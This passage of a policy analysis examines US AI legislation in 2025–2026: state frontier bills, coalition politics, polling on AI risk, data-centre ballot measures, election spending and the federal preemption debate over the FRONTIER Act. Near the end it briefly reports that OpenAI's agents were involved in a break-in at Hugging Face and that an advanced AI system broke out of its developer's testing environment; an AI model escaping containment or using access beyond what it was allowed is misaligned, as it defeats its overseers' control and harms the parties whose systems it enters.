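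Broad bills have gone through much the same process. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act attracted attention in 2025 for its long list of duties on private companies. MultiState reports that before the bill passed, legislators removed many of those duties or applied them only to public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found that no state passed a broad law on high-risk systems in 2025 comparable to Colorado's 2024 law. Legislators in several states seem to have been willing to pass both broad and narrow AI bills, as long as the bills required little of companies.

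Stringency doesn't fully explain which bills passed. HB 286 required about as much as SB 53 and failed, while SB 315 required more and passed. The difference was probably who opposed them. Newsom and Hochul objected to particular duties, so sponsors could win them over by removing those duties. The White House objected to the state regulating frontier developers at all, and it named no amendment that would have satisfied it. It also had far more influence over Republican leaders in Utah than over Democratic ones in Illinois. A sponsor facing that kind of opposition gains little by making the bill milder or narrower.

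This changes the earlier calculation about when a diluted bill is worth having. It compared a broad package that keeps a share *r* of the frontier content with a narrow bill that keeps all of it. But narrow bills lose content too. If the narrow bill keeps a share *s*, a safety group should prefer the broad one when

*q* × *r* > *p* × *s*, or equivalently *r* > (*p*/*q*) × *s*.

With the earlier illustrative chances of 0.20 for the narrow bill and 0.35 for the broad one, the broad bill had to keep 57 percent of the frontier content when *s* was 1. If the narrow bill keeps only 60 percent, the broad bill needs to keep 34 percent. Anyone who regards the power to stop a dangerous release as the point of SB 1047 will put *s* for SB 53 very low, while anyone who mainly wants governments and the public to know what developers are doing might put it above half.

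Accepting cuts also changes *p*. Suppose a full-strength narrow bill has a 10 percent chance of becoming law, and a version with 30 percent of its content has a 50 percent chance. On average, the weaker bill delivers 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the original content, compared with 0.10 for the full-strength bill. A safety group that compares its ideal frontier bill with a realistic broad package will therefore overrate the narrow option.

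## Do other AI issues crowd out catastrophic risk?

A broad alliance might hurt a safety group even if no bill loses any of its provisions on frontier AI. People who worry about political capital assume that effort and attention are fixed, so one AI issue gains only what another loses.

The assumption that other AI issues crowd out catastrophic risk fits some resources better than others. A committee has a limited number of hearing days, and an analyst writing about hiring software has less time to write about bioweapons. But legislators who come to think AI is important can take time from other subjects, and a group can hire more analysts if an alliance brings in new donors. Public attention is harder to judge because people can worry about many things at once, but most probably base their vote on only a few.

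### Do harm-focused bills use up legislators' time?

California's legislature passed bills on both catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the catastrophic-risk bill, on September 29 and SB 243, the chatbot bill, on October 13. SB 243 requires operators of chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, keep a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and remind children every three hours to take a break. New York's legislature also passed both kinds of bill that year, with rules for companion chatbots in the spring budget and the RAISE Act in June.

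Harm-focused bills do not appear to have used up California's willingness to regulate AI at the expense of SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 first, and the AI bills he vetoed in October included two harm-focused ones, SB 7, on automated decisions at work, and AB 1064, which was stricter than SB 243 about children's chatbots.

The 2024 session better fits the worry that other AI issues crowd out catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier bill, he could point to the harm-focused bills he had just signed to avoid looking indifferent to AI. But he also had plenty of harm-focused bills to sign in 2025, and he still signed the milder SB 53.

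These bills had their own sponsors and supporters. California's example therefore shows that a legislature can handle several AI issues in a year, but it doesn't show that one safety group can campaign on several without losing anything.

Utah's House came closest to openly trading one kind of bill for the other when it shelved HB 286 but sent a chatbot bill to the Senate. However, White House opposition to HB 286 explains this better than a trade does. Neither bill became law.

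Floor time in Congress is scarce, and data-centre legislation has been using some of it. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring, while the frontier AI bills were still waiting for floor time. The act would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect customers from costs that data centres create. Removing the data-centre provisions would not have freed a week of Senate time for frontier AI, though, because most of the bill concerns permitting, which has its own backers.

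Some members of Congress work on several AI issues at once. Senator Mark Warner, who has a plan for testing AI models, also proposed a bill in July that would make data centres disclose their energy and water use. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, also sponsors a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. An interest in one AI problem may well lead a legislator to others, but working on several may also leave a small office with more proposals than it can push. The number of bills a member introduces doesn't show which is happening.

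### Does worry about one harm displace worry about another?

The best experiments on public attention concern the reverse worry, which ethicists raised in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and preregistered their hypotheses.

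Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how significant it would be. The third experiment asked about all three.

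The table shows how people who read headlines about existential risk differed from the control group. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
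| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Significance of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
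| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one sizeable drop in concern, of 0.42 points, fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made AI seem more capable of immediate harm.

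People who fear dilution need to know whether talk of bias or job losses reduces concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, and its responses could help answer this, but the text of their article gives no figures for how that group's view of existential risk changed. Their data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison.

A reassuring result would address only part of the worry. Respondents can rate every harm highly, but a committee chair has to decide which bill to hear first. Reading five headlines also influences people much less than months of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from humanlike AI, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but adds that it leaves open how institutions set their agendas and divide funding, expertise and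 regulators' attention.

A research project for an AI safety course did test both directions, but on only 82 people. Respondents asked about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and those asked about bias first were no less concerned about safety. This held for how serious they thought the problem was and for their support for policy and research funding. The only significant effect was that people asked about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias (β = 0.23). People who were more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

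With so few people, that correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.07 and 0.47. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would have reliably detected only shifts of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is large for a change in question order. It could easily have missed a modest crowding-out effect.

Polls that make people rank their concerns are less reassuring. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll, existential risk came last, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Broad alliances are unlikely to have caused this result, because safety advocates had little public attention to lose in 2025. The newspaper reports that for a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions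 of dollars mainly on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

The ranking also depends on how the pollster divides the subject. Cyberattacks ranked fairly high in the same poll, and frontier bills cover cyberattacks that are large enough to be catastrophic. An advocate could probably win support for some catastrophic-risk rules from people who don't believe in extinction risk.

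### What did the data-centre votes achieve?

By November 2026 the public was paying far more attention to AI. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for the widely reported total of 56 percent. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports this breakdown and also that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

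Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that in an NBC poll the month before, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Both results can be right, because voters can consider several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

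Counts of the local ballot measures conflict. Ballotpedia's is the most useful because it sets out what the measures did. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 on November 3 and finds that voters took the restrictive side in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. However, the 40 results do not amount to 40 new restrictions:

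- Voters approved 27 measures against data centres. Five were full bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. Two of the remaining seven were only advisory.
- Voters defeated 13 measures in favour of data centres, of which seven were advisory.

Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* cites a consulting firm's figure of 44 approved restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with this. The firm appears to be Redbud Consulting, whose tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts every outcome into "Restrict" or "Allow", so its total may combine new restrictions with rejected projects. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 restrictive results out of 47 for the whole year up to November 13, with four more votes due in December.

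None of the measures in Ballotpedia's breakdown regulates what an AI model can do. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* finds that they dealt mainly with electricity demand, the size of buildings, residents' say in approvals and the terms offered to developers. The usual cap on electricity demand was 25 megawatts. In Ohio, which had the most measures, residents worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The organisers next want to amend the state constitution against large data centres, so they are still working on siting rather than moving on to AI models.

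The local votes to limit data centres will probably do little to slow dangerous AI, though a safety advocate might hope otherwise. Projects already under construction in Ohio seem likely to continue, and developers can take new ones to other states. A 25-megawatt cap would also still allow frontier training. By a rough calculation, that much power could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in most American frontier laws in five to six months. Newer chips would take less time.

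The reasons people give for opposing data centres help explain why the campaign stays local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI and the AI industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is fairly close to the aim of frontier bills.

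Views on data centres and on AI's harms are related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that, in the network's exit poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But "harm" could mean unemployment as easily as catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, attributed the anger to fear of job losses, rising energy prices and resentment of "Big Tech oligarchs" when he spoke to Nazzaro and Frazin, and did not mention extinction.

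The clearest benefit to catastrophic-risk policy may come from the candidates who won. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new Democratic senator, also spoke out about data centres. His AI plan would ban superintelligence, create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. Voters thinking about their electricity bills may have helped elect two supporters of very strict rules for frontier AI. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so either man might have won without the issue, and neither has yet cast a vote in Congress.

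### Where have safety groups spent their money?

Suppose a safety group has ten employees and assigns two of them to work on its partners' demands. The group still gets more done on its own priorities if the alliance makes the other eight more than 25 percent more effective, since 8 × 1.25 = 10. A union that could get the group a meeting with a committee chair might easily make that much difference, but a partner that only added its logo to a letter would not. Campaign-finance records don't show how groups divide their employees' time, so outsiders can't make this calculation for real coalitions.

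Some publicity work already combines catastrophic risk with other AI issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that supported people who make online videos, as part of a drive to warn the public about AI catastrophe. The fellowship required 60 percent of their output to deal with AI's effects on society, and videos about automation at work counted. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. Her audience is about 70 percent women, many of them from the African diaspora, and might not otherwise hear from people concerned about AI catastrophe. Supporting her work diverts effort from catastrophic risk if her viewers never hear about it, but it could also be a way to reach them with little effort.

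Safety groups can also buy attention. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel combined. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Public interest in catastrophic risk can evidently still grow, at least among people who already watch science videos, though people who watch a video about the issue won't necessarily vote on it.

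Elections cost far more. Public First, a network that supports stricter AI regulation and is partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares this with at least $54 million from Leading the Future, the industry-backed network that wants lighter rules.

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis of federal records by *The Intercept*, gives a combined figure of $21.3 million. That was 42 percent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

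Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the industry's money can't fully explain his loss. Public First had spent almost a quarter of its midterm money on Bores, and no coalition partner had talked it into doing so. He had sponsored a frontier bill, and Public First could have wasted the same money without any allies.

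The advertisements were often about issues other than AI. Some of Leading the Future's attacks on Bores concerned his former job at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Bellingcat's review of more than 300 online video campaigns found a similar pattern in other races. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes one ad that supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". If the industry's strategists had thought voters disliked rules for frontier AI, they would presumably have talked about those rules more.

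Bores told *The Intercept* that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But he had lost, so he had reason to find some good in the result, and a viewer who saw only an advertisement about ICE would have learned nothing about catastrophic risk. News coverage of the spending may have done more to raise the issue than the advertisements did.

Public First had better results in November, when ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Rutinel is the clearest case of a group with AI safety donors spending money on a champion of harm-focused rules. Those donors will have reason to complain if he ignores frontier AI in Congress, but if he votes for a frontier bill, they will have gained a supporter whom a stricter loyalty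 test would have excluded.

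## Do allies stop safety groups from accepting a deal?

The fight over preemption, or federal limits on state AI laws, is the best test of whether allies can veto a deal that safety groups would otherwise accept. Unions, child-safety campaigners and safety groups have opposed such limits together since 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress offered new rules for frontier AI in exchange for the limits.

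### Who defeated the moratorium?

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. They proposed almost nothing to replace the laws states would lose. Obernolte supported the moratorium but later called it a "messaging amendment", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He had not expected it to get out of committee and was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

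The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes a list by the consumer group Public Citizen that includes Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups. Unions and right-wing populists also opposed the moratorium. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots, unions wanted states to protect workers, consumer groups were defending privacy and civil rights laws, and state officials wanted to keep their powers.

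Safety groups had as much at stake as anyone, because the moratorium would have blocked both California's SB 53, which was still before the legislature, and New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature. They lobbied alongside the moratorium's other opponents, but their share of the credit for its defeat is hard to estimate. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also opposed it and could reach senators who would not have listened to an AI safety group.

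The alliance nearly broke up two days before the vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt many laws that protect children or performers' voices and likenesses. The deal did not exempt state frontier laws. If child-safety groups had accepted it, safety groups would have lost their most useful partners and probably the frontier laws too. But child-safety advocates thought the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the agreement the next day. Cruz himself was then among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, so not all of them had opposed it all along.

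Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen responded that Congress should create strong national protections "as a regulatory floor" and leave state laws alone. That attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. In both cases the alliance only had to agree to reject the proposal, because its members would have received little or nothing for accepting it.

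### What the June draft offered

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the broad draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, was the first preemption proposal to offer safety groups something substantial. It provided for safety plans, incident reports and twice-yearly audits, and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would oversee the auditors.

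In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used a model after its release, but Insurance Journal (2026) explains that they could not have required developers to test it beforehand. Trahan's office said the affected laws included a California law on summaries of training data, part of another on watermarks, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It said the frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

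Broadband Breakfast reports that the new federal transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. A safety group that accepted the deal would have had to campaign for renewal almost immediately.

### Who objected, and on what grounds?

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected preemption regardless of what Congress offered in return. MeriTalk reports that the federation's president, Liz Shuler, said it would applaud any serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed "preemption of state authority to regulate the development and implementation of AI." Her statement named no frontier rule that would have changed the federation's position.

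Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group connected to the Public First political network, was almost as firm. Its president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor that state laws provide into a federal ceiling, which he called a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress did nothing.

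Brendan Steinhauser, a leader of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, left more room for a deal. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He also said that states already did far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. He was therefore judging the draft partly by how it treated other groups' issues, though the state laws on those issues were also among those it might override.

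Opposition to the draft extended beyond safety groups and their closest allies. House Democrats' own AI panel, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, wrote in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". On June 16, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They included Doug Fiefia, whose frontier bill in Utah the White House had opposed.

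Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two trade groups as supporters of the draft, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House joined the sponsors in releasing it. That was very little support for a bill that would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

### The advertisements against Trahan

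Besides issuing statements, ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Roll Call reported on June 4 that the campaign had begun earlier that week, before the public could read the draft. Trahan had already faced criticism over preemption, so ARI may well have known what was coming, but it was campaigning against the idea rather than the published terms.

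Anton Leicht, who had warned in 2025 against building a mass movement for AI safety, saw the campaign as a sign of what alliances had done to safety groups. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, he says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

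If his description is fair, the advertisements could have come from a child-safety group. ARI had a good tactical reason for this, since voters are more likely to call their representative about a dead child than about audit rules. But a viewer would not have learned that the draft contained frontier rules, or how those rules compared with the state laws. A group that has told the public that preemption gets children killed will also find it harder to explain a later compromise.

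### Leicht's charge

Leicht thinks safety groups made two decisions that together ruled out the June bargain. They bet that waiting would get them better terms, because states would keep passing laws and the public would care more about AI. They also committed to the alliance that had beaten the moratorium, most of whose members "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". The alliance suited the waiting strategy because its members agreed on what to block. He doubts anyone could redirect it to passing a frontier law, since its members agree much less on substance.

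Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably would not have passed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who considers a similar bargain. That politician might care deeply about catastrophic risk but disagree with safety groups' partners about copyright, privacy or the economy. He suspects that, after seeing what happened to Trahan, the politician will expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it" and will keep quiet.

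He proposes creating more safety groups rather than changing ARI's leadership. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their employers go public, and he wants them to fund organisations with different allies and strategies. One might support strict rules for frontier models and a free market for all other AI, while another might work with the populist left. Legislators could then disagree about the rest of an AI bill without the frontier rules being identified with one side. If such groups had existed, one of them would have been free to support the June deal, even if the existing groups had good reason to refuse it.

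Leicht also gives the main objection to his own plan. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to regulate technology, and they have trouble winning without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A safety group that breaks with those partners to negotiate alone might gain freedom but have no votes to offer. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks its proponents overrate what extra political spending can do in contested races. They would presumably answer that unions bring members and organisers as well as money.

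### Would safety groups have refused without their allies?

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wanted federal frontier rules but opposed the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls its frontier section the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges that the draft would have done more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. His reasoning does not depend on loyalty to any ally.

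Bullock begins with the words "specifically regulating the development". No existing preemption law uses this phrase, so no precedent settles what it covers. A court might look only at a state law's stated subject, or it might consider the law's practical effect. Bullock expects courts to consider the effect because of cases such as *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court ruled that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which a federal law did not let states do.

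The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. If a state requires companies to prevent their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a court might strike down the rule even though it appears to regulate use, because the draft defined development to include training and fine-tuning. Bullock was unsure whether the draft would override such child-safety laws. He was nearly certain that it would override part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act.

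Safety groups also had their own reason to object. Bullock cares most about the state laws that legislatures would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State frontier laws were meant as foundations for stronger ones, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass such laws. A three-year freeze could therefore have left the country with 2026 rules while models became far more dangerous. Fiefia made the point at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

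Bullock's account also casts doubt on Leicht's claim that the allies would never make a deal. Bullock thinks most of the safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if the clause had been limited to what he calls "one-to-one preemption", which overrides only state frontier laws and replaces them with similar federal ones. He expects that some other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would have done the same.

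Statements by potential allies partly support him. Fiefia told the December panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC said a sufficiently strong federal law could set a common standard, with courts resolving direct conflicts as they ordinarily do. The AFL-CIO's statement is closer to Leicht's description. Some allies might have tolerated a narrow deal that left them no better or worse off, while others would have refused on principle.

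### What changed by July

The sponsors then split their package into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the Science Committee in July. The catastrophic-risk rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on July 23 after seven weeks of feedback.

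The new preemption clause was close to what Bullock had asked for. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in just three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says in its official summary that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

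| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Unknown until the full text appears |
| A state audit rule stricter than the federal one | Frozen | Overridden | Survives |

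The July version was worse for safety groups in one respect, because it would have made preemption permanent. It would have spared most of the laws their allies cared about, but not the state frontier laws. If the alliance had existed only to serve its other members, it might have stopped opposing preemption at that point.

ARI kept objecting, although it was less hostile than in June. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the sponsors' response to some of the public interest groups' concerns. But he criticised the preemption for being permanent and for starting at once, when the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his objection to the timing, since developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their first federal safety plans. For much of that year, states might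 be unable to enforce their own transparency rules even though no federal plan was due.

Carson also objected to how the bill handles catastrophic risk. The bill asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and developers would make the first judgement, before deciding whether to release the model. The government could intervene later with an emergency order. ARI did not want companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model to make the initial decision, and this objection did not come from unions or child-safety groups. But Carson also mentioned an ally's worry that loose drafting might endanger state laws protecting patients and consumers.

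Other safety groups were friendlier. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, calling the bill "very much a step in the right direction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent audits, considered it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, and Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". Trahan's office chose these quotations, and several of the people quoted still wanted changes. Even so, they publicly praised a bill that included preemption seven weeks after the alliance had rejected one.

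If the allies had a veto in July, it did not bind all of the safety groups. ARI's position does not prove that it was protecting its partners, because it could object to permanent, immediate preemption purely on safety grounds. Congress has not yet produced a bill that would keep state frontier laws until equivalent federal rules took effect and change nothing else. If ARI refused to support such a bill because the AFL-CIO disliked it, that would be clearer evidence of a veto.

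### From a ceiling to a floor

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November 19 outline changed the clause to floor preemption. California could keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal rule, and a state with no frontier law would still be covered by the federal minimum. Safety groups would no longer have to trade away future state laws, and their allies would have much less to fear.

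Obernolte had not agreed to this, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance the new version without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. When Obernolte introduced the July bill, he stressed clear rules for developers and continued American leadership in AI, and both sponsors presented a single national standard as one of its main benefits. Under a floor, companies would still have to follow stricter rules wherever a state adopted them.

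The industry may therefore lose interest in the bill. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that he wanted a "harmonized national approach", not preemption "for its own sake". A developer already facing strict rules in California and New York gains little from a federal law that leaves those rules in place and adds new ones. The clause that made the June draft unacceptable to the alliance was also the main reason for some Republicans and companies to support the draft.

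### Why did the terms improve?

The alliance probably deserves much of the credit for the narrower clause in July. Its members had complained most loudly about preemption, and the revised bill expressly protected the state laws they had mentioned, on children and consumers. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, crediting "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". But researchers who wanted to improve the draft had also talked to the sponsors, and they may have suggested the change that opponents had shown was needed.

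The July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain the new preemption clause. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21, and the official summary of the bill, dated the same day, already includes the narrower clause. The news did help the sponsors make their case. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the bill, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

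An earlier order against Anthropic more likely influenced the bill's new emergency powers. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, one of its most capable models, because of worries about the model's cyber abilities. Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, without any of the procedures that a purpose-built law would provide. The FRONTIER Act would give developers hearings and court review, and would make its own process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Those provisions read like a response to the June 12 order, although the sponsors don't mention it in their published statements.

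The midterm elections were the main reason for the November change. Trahan published the floor 16 days after her party won both chambers, when she needed a Republican partner much less to get a bill through the House. Axios had forecast in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework rather than her bipartisan deal. Public Citizen had asked for a floor a year earlier, and the alliance had kept up the demand. The election produced a House majority that might vote for one.

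Waiting has therefore improved the terms offered to the safety groups, but partly because of an election result that nobody could be sure of in June. No law has passed yet. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the end of November. Even with 56 seats in the next Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then President Trump's signature.

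### What waiting costs

A better deal is worth waiting for only if the delay is short enough. Suppose an early federal law would deliver 0.6 units of safety benefit a year and a better one would deliver 0.9. Over four years, the early law would deliver 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units. If the better law started 16 months late, it would have two years and eight months left and would also deliver 2.4 units. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than 16 months.

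The example assumes that both laws were certain to pass, but neither was. If the early law was sure to pass and the better one had only an even chance, holding out for the better one would be worth at most 1.8 units, even with no delay. In reality the June draft had little support, so refusing it may have lost almost nothing. The example also treats every year as equally dangerous and ignores state laws. A freeze that blocked stronger state rules would make the early law less valuable, while a catastrophe during the wait would make the delay very harmful.

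Bullock describes some of the drawbacks of having no federal law. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license auditors, forbid conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. California has a similar problem with safety plans. Elon Musk's xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a sparse plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

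Federal expertise also takes years to build. If a dangerous model appears before Congress has created an agency that understands it, officials will have to improvise, as they did in June. Even a weak first law has some value if it comes early, because staff learn how to examine developers and can enforce stronger rules later. This is probably the best argument for having taken the June deal. Its strength depends on the officials in charge, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

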